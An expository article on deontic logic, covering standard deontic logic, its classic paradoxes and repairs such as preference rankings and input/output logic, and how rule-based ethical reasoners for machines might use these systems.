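# Deontic logics and their adaptation to different moral traditions in machine ethics

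## What is a deontic logic, and what would a machine do with one?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from the Greek *deon*, "that which is binding". Deontic logicians study what follows from statements about what people ought to do and may do, rather than from statements about how things are or must be. The subject has medieval roots and took its modern symbolic form in the 1950s. Philosophers use it to examine moral arguments, and computer scientists use it to write rules that a program can apply.

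The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) opens with the example of a car you have borrowed from a friend and must return by noon. Buying your friend dinner as well would be more than anyone could demand. It follows, without any knowledge of cars, that keeping the car past noon is forbidden and buying dinner is optional. Returning the car by noon is also permitted, since it would be strange to have a duty to do something you may not do.

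Logicians write such statements by putting one of three operators in front of a sentence: O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that". If *r* stands for "you return the car by noon" and ¬ for "not", the first two statements about the car are O *r* and F ¬*r*.

### Five statuses and a square

The traditional scheme has five statuses, and O alone is enough to define the other four.

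| Status of *p* | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O *p* | returning the car by noon |
| Permissible | P *p* = ¬O¬*p* | returning the car; buying dinner |
| Impermissible | F *p* = O¬*p* | keeping the car past noon |
| Omissible | ¬O *p* | buying dinner; keeping the car past noon |
| Optional | ¬O *p* and ¬O¬*p* | buying dinner; not buying it |

"Omissible" is the unfamiliar one. It covers whatever you need not do, and so it includes everything forbidden.

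The first four statuses form a square, with "obligatory" at the top left, "impermissible" at the top right, "permissible" below "obligatory", and "omissible" below "impermissible". Each top status implies the one below it. Diagonally opposite statuses are contradictories, so exactly one of each pair applies to any *p*. The two top statuses never apply together, and at least one of the bottom two always applies. When both bottom statuses apply, *p* is optional.

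The operators O, P and F are interdefinable, which means that any one of them can be taken as basic and the other two defined from it with negation. Using these definitions commits one to the view that a permission is only the absence of a contrary obligation, and a prohibition is only an obligation to refrain.

The square also assumes that obligations never conflict. Its top edge, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, is defined as ¬(O *p* and O¬*p*). Its left edge, that the obligatory is permitted, is defined as "if O *p*, then ¬O¬*p*", which is the same claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the whole square holds if and only if this assumption does.

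### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL, or KD) turns this scheme into a formal system. Its semantics uses possible worlds, each a complete way that things could be. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everyone in them meets all the obligations that hold in the given world. SDL's truth conditions can be stated briefly in terms of these acceptable worlds.

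- O *p* is true at a world if *p* holds in every world acceptable from it.
- P *p* is true if *p* holds in at least one of them.
- F *p* is true if *p* holds in none.

The logic has two characteristic axioms:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*)
- D: O *p* → ¬O¬*p*

SDL adds to these the truths of ordinary propositional logic, the usual rule for drawing a conclusion from an "if-then" statement, and a rule that makes every provable statement obligatory. Axiom K allows reasoning inside the scope of an obligation. If *p* implies *q* in every acceptable world, and *p* holds in all of them, then *q* does too. Axiom D is the no-conflict principle again, which holds because SDL requires every world to have at least one acceptable world.

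A model with four worlds is enough to see this at work. Let *d* stand for "you buy dinner".

| World | Car back by noon (*r*) | Dinner (*d*) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |
| w3 | no | yes | no |
| w4 | no | no | no |

Suppose that w4 is the actual world, where you kept the car and bought nothing. Since *r* holds in both acceptable worlds, O *r* is true at w4, although *r* itself is false there. This is the main difference between obligation and necessity. Whatever is necessary is true, but an obligation still holds when someone breaks it. Since ¬*r* holds in neither acceptable world, F ¬*r* is also true. Dinner happens in w1 but not in w2, so P *d* and P ¬*d* are both true and dinner is optional.

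If the "yes" in the last column were removed for w1 and w2, no world would be acceptable. "*r* holds in every acceptable world" would then be true because there would be no counterexample, and so would "¬*r* holds in every acceptable world". You would have to both return the car and keep it, and nothing would be permitted. The requirement that at least one world be acceptable is there to exclude this case.

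The model also sorts worlds into only two groups, so it cannot rank w1 above w2 because dinner is generous, or w3 above w4 because dinner at least makes some amends. SDL also has well-known paradoxes, and it remains the benchmark mainly because so many other systems start by altering it.

### From "necessarily" to "ought"

Scholars noticed long ago that "must" in morals resembles "must" in logic. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace this idea through European philosophy. Many fourteenth-century logicians treated obligation as a kind of necessity and permission as a kind of possibility, and they already used the equivalences in the table above. Ibn Ḥazm, a jurist in Muslim Spain, had drawn a similar parallel earlier. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz defined the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do, and the obligatory as what is necessary. Five hundred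 years before him, Peter Abelard had done the reverse, defining the necessary as what nature demands and the possible as what nature allows.

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first attempt at a deontic logic in modern symbols in 1926. It failed because, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, it implies that something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case.

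Deontic logic as it is now studied began with a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, which he later reprinted in a volume of essays. *Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1956) takes permission as its one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. Von Wright's operators apply to types of act, such as smoking or repaying a loan, whereas those of SDL apply to sentences. In his example, smoking and not smoking are both permitted in a smoking compartment, so smoking there is "indifferent".

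Two questions he faced show how much of a deontic logic is a matter of choice. He asked whether an act and its negation could both be forbidden, so that whatever the agent did would be forbidden. Analogy with other logics did not settle this, because a proposition and its negation cannot both be impossible, but a property and its negation can both be empty if nothing exists. He relied instead on ordinary language, in which people refuse to call one act both obligatory and forbidden, and adopted the principle that later became axiom D. He also asked whether an act that one performs whatever one does, such as either repaying or not repaying, is obligatory. He found no argument either way and left the question open. SDL makes such acts obligatory, largely because that keeps it within a well-studied family of logics.

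### Rules for machines

In machine ethics, computer scientists and philosophers try to build machines that act ethically of their own accord. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 such systems. Some researchers want to keep increasingly autonomous machines from doing harm, while others expect that programming ethical theories will help them understand those theories better. The usual goal is what the philosopher James Moor called an explicit ethical agent, a machine whose program contains moral premises and reasons from them. A cash machine, by contrast, deals honestly with its customers only because its designers built it that way, and it has no representation of honesty.

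Machine ethics overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Vishwanath and Slavkovik say in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that machine ethicists mostly start from moral philosophy, while alignment researchers tend to start from human feedback and shared values.

A machine could use a deontic logic to check its plans before acting on them. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a design in which a planner proposes an action and a separate "ethical reasoner" compares it with an explicit body of moral or legal rules, then returns a verdict and an explanation. Suppose a household assistant plans to keep the borrowed car until two o'clock because that saves a taxi fare. The reasoner has O *r* among its rules, infers that the plan is forbidden, stops it and cites the rule. Much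 of the design's appeal is that it works whether the planner is a neural network or an older kind of system.

A reasoner of this kind can also compare whole moral codes. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes an early project with two imaginary hospital robots. One patient depended on life support, and the other needed very costly pain medication. The researchers wrote several candidate codes in a deontic logic. These ranged from a harsh utilitarian code, under which the robots would end the first patient's life to obtain organs and delay the second patient's medication, to a benevolent one, under which they would do neither. A theorem prover (a program that searches for or checks proofs) then worked out the consequences of each code so that people could choose which one the robots should follow. If the automated reasoning failed, the robots were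 to stop and ask a human.

Verification is one of two reasons that advocates of explicit rules usually give for them. Engineers can prove that a system keeps to a stated rule in every situation their model covers, whereas testing checks only a sample of those situations. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes several recent cases. Priya and Rao, for instance, combined deontic operators with operators for time, and used automated proof to check properties such as fairness in loan-prediction systems and in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Dennis and colleagues proved that an autonomous agent chooses the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy. Such a proof does not show whether the policy is a good one.

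The other reason is explanation. Dyoub and colleagues argue that verified good behaviour does not justify trust unless the machine can also give the grounds for its decisions. A chain of rules gives those grounds in a form people can read. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) makes a similar case for a logic of defeasible rules, meaning rules whose conclusions give way when a stronger rule applies. In such a logic, the inference itself is the justification and shows which considerations prevailed. This seems right, but somebody or something still has to tell the reasoner that a given plan amounts to keeping the car past noon. If that description is wrong, the reasoner will reach the wrong verdict even when its proof is valid and its explanation is clear.

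*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares logic with other approaches to machine ethics. Top-down systems start from a theory or a set of rules, bottom-up systems learn from examples, and hybrids combine the two. Logic is one top-down method. Another is to attach numbers to outcomes, as in Jeremy, a program that adds up the pleasure and displeasure of everyone affected. The best-known bottom-up system in the survey is Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's everyday moral judgements. It answered questions about almost anything, but critics found its answers inconsistent and easy to change by rewording the question. MedEthEx, a hybrid, learned from a biomedical ethicist's verdicts how to balance duties such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm.

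Logic-based work accounts for 25 of the 52 entries in the survey's table of decision methods, which is a representative selection rather than a complete list. Only a handful of those 25 use deontic operators. Zhong and colleagues credit the logic-based approach with transparency and traceability. Its practical weaknesses are that people have to encode all the relevant information by hand, the results are inflexible, and few projects have produced a complete system in a real setting.

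Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, observe that researchers aligning today's language models mainly retrain them, adjust their internal activity or give them written principles in plain language, and have used very little of the older research on normative systems. They propose treating norms as constraints that determine which actions are acceptable, and values as quantities for the machine to maximise when choosing among those actions. If no action satisfies every norm, the machine faces an unresolved conflict.

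A machine can have a permissive default, under which it may do anything that no norm forbids, or a restrictive default, under which it may do only what some norm explicitly permits or requires. The two coincide in standard deontic logic (SDL), which defines "permitted" as "not forbidden". An engineer who wants to choose between them has to drop that definition and treat a permission as something a norm grants.

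### Content, priority and structure

If the machine has to serve people from more than one moral tradition, their differences can lie at three levels, each of which requires a different fix.

Differences of content are differences in which norms hold. Zhong and colleagues mention EtiCor, a collection of social norms from five regions of the world, drawn from sources such as websites and tour-guide pamphlets. If people in one place expect a handshake on meeting and people in another find it rude, a robot needs O *h* in its list of norms for the first place and F *h* in its list for the second. It can reason from both lists with the same logic.

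Priority concerns which norm takes precedence when two conflict. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that duties such as keeping promises and helping others each carry weight, and that any of them may outweigh another depending on the circumstances. These two duties conflict if, on the way to return the car, you pass an injured stranger who needs a lift to hospital. Two communities may accept both duties and still disagree about which comes first. SDL can't represent this disagreement, because axiom D rules out conflicting obligations and the language has no symbol for ranking them. But a single richer logic that can express rankings will serve both communities, with each supplying its own.

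Moral traditions differ in structure when they recognize different kinds of normative concept. Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher writing at the end of the nineteenth century, divided acts into the meritorious, the correct (roughly, the obligatory), the merely excusable and the reprehensible. By his "law of omission", as Hilpinen and McNamara set it out, an act is meritorious exactly when leaving it undone is excusable. For example, buying your friend dinner is admirable, and not buying it is a little disappointing but allowed. SDL cannot express this difference. In the four-world model, buying dinner and not buying it are both optional, and every status in the first table that applies to one applies to the other, so no definition built from those statuses could identify buying dinner as the better act. Adding more norms would not supply the missing concept. The logic needs a new operator,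 or an ordering of the acceptable worlds from better to worse.

People whose logic already has room for priorities need to build a new one only for this last sort of difference. The design of Benzmüller and colleagues puts the logic, the moral or legal theory and the particular cases in three separate layers. A handshake rule or a ranking of duties belongs in the theory layer, while Meinong's merit requires changes to the logic layer.

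Logicians were slow to examine how far the world's moral traditions differ in structure. In their 2012 history, Hilpinen and McNamara wrote that they knew of no relevant work outside the Western tradition, except by some Islamic philosophers. They had asked experts about South Asian texts, among others, and found no secondary literature to draw on.

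## Where does standard deontic logic go wrong, and what repairs it?

Most of the known problems with standard deontic logic (SDL) appear when someone takes a few sentences about duty that could plainly be true together, translates them into SDL, and derives something absurd. The derivations are short, and the repairs differ mainly in which step they block.

### Ross's paradox and free choice

Several of the derivations use a rule called RM, or inheritance, by which whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. The rule follows from SDL's axioms. If *p* → *q* is provable, then O(*p* → *q*) holds, because SDL makes every provable statement obligatory. Axiom K then gives O *p* → O *q*.

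Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, identified the best-known problem with standard deontic logic in 1941. Let *m* stand for "you mail the letter", *b* for "you burn the letter" and ∨ for "or".

1. O *m* (premise)
2. *m* → (*m* ∨ *b*) (a truth of propositional logic)
3. O *m* → O(*m* ∨ *b*) (from 2, by RM)
4. O(*m* ∨ *b*) (from 1 and 3)

Someone who burns the letter fulfils the obligation in line 4 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could claim to have done at least one thing right.

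Some logicians see no paradox here. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attribute the apparent problem to an elementary confusion. Héctor-Neri Castañeda argued that line 4 is true but sounds wrong because nobody who knows that you must mail the letter would tell you only that you must mail it or burn it. This is fairly convincing as long as line 1 is also taken into account, because burning the letter still violates line 1. It is less reassuring for a program that passes its obligations to a planner one at a time, since a planner that received only line 4 might well burn the letter.

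The alternative is to give up RM. In "neighbourhood" semantics, each world has a list of the propositions that are obligatory there, and a proposition isn't on the list just because it follows from another one that is. That blocks line 3, but it also blocks inferences that people want, such as the step from "you ought to return the car and recharge it" to "you ought to return the car", which also uses RM.

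The same step goes wrong in Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, the victim of a robbery. If one translates this as O(Jones helps Smith ∧ someone robbed Smith), where ∧ means "and", RM makes the robbery obligatory. Castañeda and others replied that this translation is wrong because the robbery is a condition of the duty, not part of what it demands, and so belongs outside the operator.

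Permission has a related problem. A host who says "You may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" seems to permit each. In SDL, P(*p* ∨ *q*) means only that at least one acceptable world contains one or the other, so neither P *p* nor P *q* follows. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what happens if one adds the missing principle:

1. P(*p* ∨ *q*) → (P *p* ∧ P *q*) (the new principle)
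2. P *p* → P(*p* ∨ *q*) (by RM)
3. P *p* → P *q* (from 1 and 2)

Since *p* and *q* can be any sentences, everything is permitted if anything is, so nothing can be obligatory. If you were obliged to return the car, axiom D would imply that you may return it, and line 3 would then imply that you may keep it, which contradicts the obligation. But SDL makes logical truths obligatory, so the enlarged system is inconsistent.

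The usual reply is that "permitted" has two senses. An act is weakly permitted if at least one way of doing it is acceptable, and strongly permitted if every way of doing it is. Line 1 holds only for strong permission and line 2 only for weak permission. But strong permission is rare. A host who forbids smoking has not strongly permitted a guest to sleep on the sofa-bed, because sleeping there while smoking is one way of doing it.

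### Genuine dilemmas

Suppose you promised one friend that you would meet Jones now and another that you would not. Let *j* stand for "you meet Jones".

1. O *j* (premise)
2. O ¬*j* (premise)
3. ¬*j* → (*j* → *q*) (a truth of propositional logic)
4. O(*j* → *q*) (from 2 and 3, by RM)
5. O *q* (from 1 and 4, by K)

Axiom D rules out lines 1 and 2 together, so your two promises are contradictory in SDL. Deleting D does not help much, because lines 3 to 5 don't use it. The sentence *q* can be anything, so your two promises would oblige you even to burn down your house. RM and K together produce this collapse, which is called deontic explosion.

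One can stop it by refusing to combine separate obligations into a joint one, by restricting RM, or by adopting a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Each of these also blocks inferences we want to keep. Suppose you also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if you visit him. Neither duty has anything to do with Jones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that under any of the three repairs you can no longer infer that you ought to give Tom the letter. Adaptive logics preserve this inference by suspending SDL's rules only for the obligations that conflict.

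A different reply is that SDL describes only what you ought to do all things considered. If your child is choking, the duty to rush to hospital overrides your promise to meet a friend for lunch, so only the first duty counts. This is reasonable when one duty outweighs the other, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between two promises of equal weight. It also doesn't explain how to determine which duty prevails, for which logicians often use defeasible rules.

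### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the most influential of these problems in 1963. It consists of four statements. A man ought to go and help his neighbours (*h*). It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming (*t*). If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go.

1. O *h* (premise)
2. O(*h* → *t*) (premise)
3. ¬*h* → O ¬*t* (premise)
4. ¬*h* (premise)
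5. O *t* (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. O ¬*t* (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O ¬*t* (from 5, by D)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, although the story is ordinary. Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once someone has violated another obligation. Apologies, fines and damage control depend on such obligations, so a logic that can't represent them without contradiction is of little use to lawyers, or to machines that sometimes fail.

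The contradiction depends on K and D, but hardly anyone thinks they are at fault. An obvious possible cause is scope, since O applies to the whole conditional in line 2 but only to its second half in line 3. Making the two lines uniform removes the contradiction, but it also makes one line follow from another, whereas none of the four English sentences follows from the others. If line 3 becomes O(¬*h* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1 by RM, and so does O(¬*h* → *t*), which gives the opposite advice. If line 2 becomes *h* → O *t*, it follows from line 4 alone, because SDL's "if" makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false.

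Dropping axiom D is no better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a similar case, in which you break a promise to help a friend and so ought to apologise. Without D, you still face a dilemma about apologising, and explosion follows. One can also derive that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. This second result, known as the pragmatic oddity, turns up in many proposed solutions.

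Most logicians conclude that SDL's "if" is wrong for conditional duties. Some replace it with a counterfactual "if", as in "if you were to break your promise, you would have to apologise". The result again depends on the scope of "ought". If it covers only the second half of each conditional, the set is consistent but the pragmatic oddity remains. If it covers all of the first conditional but only the second half of the other, the contradiction returns. If it covers all of both, the contrary-to-duty sentence is probably false, because in an ideal world you keep your promise and do not apologise, and the most similar world in which you break it is presumably one where you still do not apologise.

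The paradox also exposed two patterns of inference that are easy to confuse. In factual detachment, you infer O *q* from the fact that *p* and the rule that *q* is obligatory given *p*. In deontic detachment, you infer O *q* from that rule and O *p*. Line 6 uses factual detachment, and line 5 uses deontic detachment. Accepting both without restriction reproduces the conflict, so a repair has to restrict at least one.

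### Gentle murder

James Forrester's 1984 example, which has a counterpart in Sanskrit ritual texts, makes the choice harder. In it, Doe ought not to kill his mother (*k*), but if he does, he ought to kill her gently (*g*).

1. O ¬*k* (premise)
2. *k* → O *g* (premise)
3. *k* (premise)
4. O *g* (from 2 and 3)
5. *g* → *k* (killing her gently is killing her)
6. O *k* (from 4 and 5, by RM)
7. ¬O ¬*k* (from 6, by D)

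Line 7 contradicts line 1, but line 6 is already unacceptable, since it means that Doe ought to kill his mother because he is going to. This result depends on RM. One can avoid it by rejecting RM or by reading line 2 as a kind of conditional that does not yield line 4.

Another reply also appeals to scope, using Castañeda's distinction between the actions a duty requires and the circumstances in which it arises. In Forrester's case, the killing is then a circumstance, and the duty requires only gentleness. Line 5 fails because being gentle does not imply killing anyone. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Castañeda's theory suffers from the pragmatic oddity.

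Forrester's case is also a problem for defenders of factual detachment, who tend to call the original duty in a contrary-to-duty case "ideal" and the detached one "actual". These labels sound harmless in Chisholm's story, but in Forrester's they mean that Doe's actual duty is to kill gently, even though Doe could avoid the murder altogether.

### Ranking the worlds

In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson replaced SDL's two groups of worlds with a ranking from better to worse, and Lennart Åqvist later worked out axioms for logics of this kind. These logics take conditional obligation as basic. O(A/B), or "A is obligatory given B", is true when A holds in all the best worlds where B holds. The unconditional O A means that A is obligatory given a tautology. Since a tautology holds in every world, O A is true when A holds in all the best worlds overall.

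Xavier Parent introduces these logics with Chisholm's story in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021). The story needs four worlds.

| World | Helps (*h*) | Tells (*t*) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | yes | yes | best |
| c2 | yes | no | middle |
| c3 | no | no | middle |
| c4 | no | yes | worst |

Suppose that c3 is the actual world.

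- O *h* is true, because the man helps in c1, the best world overall.
- O(*t*/*h*) is true, because c1 is also the best world in which he helps, and he tells his neighbours there.
- O(¬*t*/¬*h*) is true, because c3 is better than c4, and he tells them nothing in c3.
- ¬*h* is true, because he stays at home in c3.

All four sentences are true together, however c2 and c3 are ordered. None of them follows from the others, because for each one, some ranking and actual world make it false and the other three true.

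Doe's case works in the same way. If worlds without a murder rank first, those with a gentle murder second and those with a brutal one last, O ¬*k* and O(*g*/*k*) are both true even in a world where Doe kills. O *g* does not follow, so the argument fails. But O(*k*/*k*), "given that Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her", is still true, because he trivially kills her in the best worlds where he kills her. Ross's paradox is unaffected, because if you mail a letter in all the best worlds, you mail or burn it in all of them.

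The failure of factual detachment blocks the contradiction. The man is at home, and he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming if he stays at home, yet O ¬*t* is false because he tells them in c1. If conditional duties never turn into plain ones, it is hard to see what they are for. Supporters of the approach usually allow detachment when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any longer. They then have to say when that happens, which may be when the man decides to stay at home or only once it is too late to set out.

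A second problem is that obligations in a ranking logic do not automatically carry over to more specific circumstances. A child told not to eat with their fingers will reasonably assume that the rule also holds at breakfast, but O(A/B) does not imply O(A/B ∧ C), because the best worlds where both B and C hold may be quite different from the best worlds where B holds. This is useful when C is an exception to the rule, but otherwise it blocks reasonable inferences.

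John Horty's standard example uses table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers (O ¬*f*), but if your host serves asparagus, you ought to (O(*f*/*a*)). If one of the best worlds overall had asparagus in it, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, so you would eat with your fingers there under the second rule but not under the first. Hence none of the best worlds contains asparagus, and the logic forbids the exceptional case by implying that you ought not to be served asparagus (O ¬*a*).

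*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) repairs this by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. Being served asparagus can then be unusual without being bad. A world does not rank lower in goodness for breaking a general rule if it obeys a more specific rule that overrides it. The logic must not treat the rule about killing gently as an override, or Doe's duty not to kill would vanish once he killed. Parent's test is whether one could obey the general rule while the specific rule's condition holds. You can keep your fingers clean while facing a plate of asparagus, so the asparagus rule is an exception. Doe cannot refrain from killing while killing, so the rule about gentleness is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the original duty stays in force. The test is simple and seems to sort these examples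 correctly, but the repair requires someone to supply a list of what is normal as well as a list of duties.

Even "best" is open to dispute, since it can mean either that a world is at least as good as every other or that no other world is strictly better. The two definitions agree if all worlds can be compared. But two worlds might be incomparable, as the outcomes of a hard moral choice might be, so that neither is at least as good as the other. If no other world is better than either, the second definition makes both best, while the first leaves no best world and so makes everything vacuously obligatory.

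The choice also affects which inferences are valid. One plausible principle is that doing something permitted leaves your other obligations unchanged. Under the first definition, this holds whenever "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Under the second, all worlds must also be comparable. Some moral philosophers and economists reject transitivity, and *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) sets out weaker conditions, one of which only forbids circular rankings. There may also be no best world, if for every world there is a better one. Logicians often rule this out by assumption, though David Lewis, among others, objected.

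### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones also start from conditional obligation, but derive two kinds of plain obligation from it. They distinguish facts that are fixed given what people have decided to do from facts that are fixed whatever people decide. O(A/B) means that A is obligatory in any context where B is fixed, provided that A is possible. If O(A/B) holds, B is fixed given what people have decided, and A and its negation are both still open, then A is *actually* obligatory. If O(A/B) holds, B is fixed whatever people decide, and A and its negation were both open before any decision, then A is *ideally* obligatory.

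In the promise example, suppose you have made up your mind not to help your friend on Friday, and will see her on Saturday as usual. You have an ideal obligation to keep the promise and not apologise, but an actual obligation to apologise. These don't conflict, because axiom D forbids conflicts only between obligations of the same kind. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because the logic doesn't combine an ideal duty to keep the promise with an actual duty to apologise for breaking it. The logic also shows that you have violated an obligation, and it treats the two conditional duties alike.

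The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. First, "ought" does not seem to be ambiguous in this way, and the two duties look more like ordinary duties that apply at different times. Second, and more seriously, it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. It cannot be both, because you cannot apologise and also keep the promise without apologising. If actual obligations guide you, you can escape a duty by deciding to break it, since that decision makes the apology your actual duty, even though you could still change your mind and turn up on Friday. This seems to me the weak point of the approach, and a designer would have good reason to worry about a machine that could escape its duties by planning to break them.

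An odd result also follows from the axioms of Carmo and Jones's most recent system, published in 2022, as Kjos-Hanssen (2026) showed in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*. A student can get an A, B, C, D or F in an exam.

1. Given an A or a B, it ought to be an A. (premise)
2. Given a C or a D, it ought to be a C. (premise)
3. Given an A or a B, it ought to be "A or C", which in that context just means an A.
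4. Given a C or a D, it ought to be "A or C", which in that context just means a C.
5. Given an A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", since this holds in both of the smaller contexts.
6. Given a B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", since this is still possible.
7. Given a B, C or D, it ought to be a C.

So a student who cannot get an A ought to get a C and not a B. Each step uses a principle that seems plausible. For example, one principle is that an obligation still holds in a narrower context if one can still fulfil it.

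The strongest version of the 1997 system does worse, because its models allow at most one forbidden world, as Kjos-Hanssen proved and checked in the theorem prover Lean. Chisholm's duty to help forbids two of the four worlds in the table, c3 and c4, so this system cannot make O *h* true over those four worlds.

### Duty as what avoids a violation

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to do without a basic "ought". They added a single constant to the ordinary logic of necessity. In Anderson's version the constant is *s*, which stands for "someone has violated a norm", and the definition reads

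O *p* = □(¬*p* → *s*)

where □ means "necessarily". You ought to return the car by noon if, necessarily, not returning it brings a violation. Kanger used the opposite constant, "all normative demands are met", and defined the obligatory as whatever that necessarily requires. Both added the axiom that it is possible for nobody to violate anything.

Everything provable in SDL is also provable under the reduction, so on its own the reduction fixes none of the five problems. But it can express possibility as well as duty, and it makes "ought implies can" a theorem. If a world without violations is possible, and *p* holds in every such world, then *p* is possible. Assuming also that whatever is necessary is true, one can infer from O *p* and ¬*p* that a violation has occurred, which is useful in a program that monitors compliance. Computer scientists have adapted the idea to actions by calling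 an action forbidden if carrying it out always leads to a violation.

Dilemmas, however, are a bigger problem in the reduced logic than in SDL. Suppose you ought to be at the lunch and ought to be at the hospital, but cannot be at both. SDL has no way to express "cannot", so the two duties are consistent in it. In the reduced logic, you would be at both places in any world without violations. Because an axiom guarantees that such a world is possible, the case is contradictory.

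Another objection is that the definition is circular. A violation seems to be a failure to do what one ought, so the definition would use "ought" to define "ought". Anderson first read *s* as saying that someone is liable to a sanction. This avoids the circle, unless "liable" means that others are permitted to punish you, but it fits some duties badly. People often think they have a duty to be generous, although nobody has the right to punish them for falling short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a world free of past, present and future violations is a poor guide to what people should do. For example, parents ought to lock the front door at night, but if no one had ever violated any norm, there would be no burglars and no need for locks.

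### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic grew out of Jørgensen's dilemma. Many philosophers have held that norms are neither true nor false. If logic is about what follows from what is true, there can be no logic of norms, yet some norms plainly follow from others. A common answer separates norms from statements about norms and holds that only the statements are true or false. For example, an official can use the sentence "You may park here for an hour" to grant a permission, while a passer-by can use it to describe the local rules.

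David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre built a logic on this idea in 2000. They write a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that given *a*, it ought to be that *x*. The pair has no truth value, and works more like a line in a lookup table. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, presents their simplest operation, "simple-minded output", as

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

Here N is a set of norms, A is a set of facts, and Cn gives all the logical consequences of a set. Reading the formula from the inside out, we first derive everything that follows from the facts. We then collect the second member of each norm whose first member is among those consequences. The obligations in force are the collected members and everything that follows from them.

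Take three norms about a borrowed electric car:

- (borrowed, returned)
- (drained, recharged)
- (returned ∧ recharged, owner informed)

Suppose you have borrowed the car and drained its battery. The first two norms apply, so you ought to return the car and recharge it, but the third does not, because its condition is not yet a fact. A stronger operation, "reusable" output, treats obligations as if they were facts and applies the norms again, which adds that you ought to inform the owner. If you know only that you borrowed the car or drained the battery, simple-minded output contains only logical truths. "Basic" output allows reasoning by cases, so it includes an obligation to return the car or recharge it. A fourth operation combines reuse with reasoning by cases.

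The facts never pass into the output, so having borrowed is not among your obligations, and nothing like O(*k*/*k*) arises. Breaking a norm does not cause a contradiction either. Given the norm that one must not kill and the fact that Doe has killed, the output is only that he must not kill.

One can also define simple-minded output by rules for deriving new pairs from old ones, as *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) does. One rule lets the second member of a pair be weakened, so (letter written, mailed) yields (letter written, mailed ∨ burned), which reproduces Ross's paradox. Another lets the first member be strengthened, so the ban on eating with your fingers extends to asparagus and conflicts with the asparagus rule.

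Chisholm's story shows the limits of the basic output operations. The norms are (⊤, *h*), (*h*, *t*) and (¬*h*, ¬*t*), where ⊤ is a tautology, and the fact is ¬*h*. Simple-minded output gives *h* and ¬*t*, so the man ought to go without telling anyone, which is the pragmatic oddity again. With reusable output, *h* triggers *t*, so the output contains both *t* and ¬*t*, and everything becomes obligatory.

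Makinson and van der Torre remedied this a year later by constraining the output. Their method keeps as many norms as possible while ensuring that the output is consistent with a given set of sentences, here the fact that the man stays at home. It therefore drops the norm (⊤, *h*) and keeps the other two, so he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

This also works for dilemmas. Given norms both for and against meeting Jones, there are two largest consistent sets, one with each norm. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets yield, and so derives no obligation about meeting Jones. Both sets keep the norms about Tom, however, so with reusable output you still ought to hand over the letter. A bolder reasoner accepts whatever either set yields, and so gets two conflicting obligations about Jones, but no explosion, because the reasoner never combines them.

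Constrained output has considerable drawbacks. In Chisholm's case, the output no longer includes the duty to help, although the man is still violating it, so a program that needs to report violations must track them separately. Steen notes that constrained output has no known proof theory, or set of rules for deriving its results step by step, and that reasoning with it is computationally harder than reasoning with unconstrained output. Steen's program gets around the lack of a proof theory by turning each question into a series of ordinary problems in propositional logic.

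This framework also loses expressive power. It treats an obligation as an item in an output set rather than a sentence, so it is unclear how to put one inside a larger sentence. For example, "Some people believe that murder is wrong" and "it is permissible to make voting obligatory" have no obvious translation. It is also unclear how to combine the framework with logics of knowledge or action.

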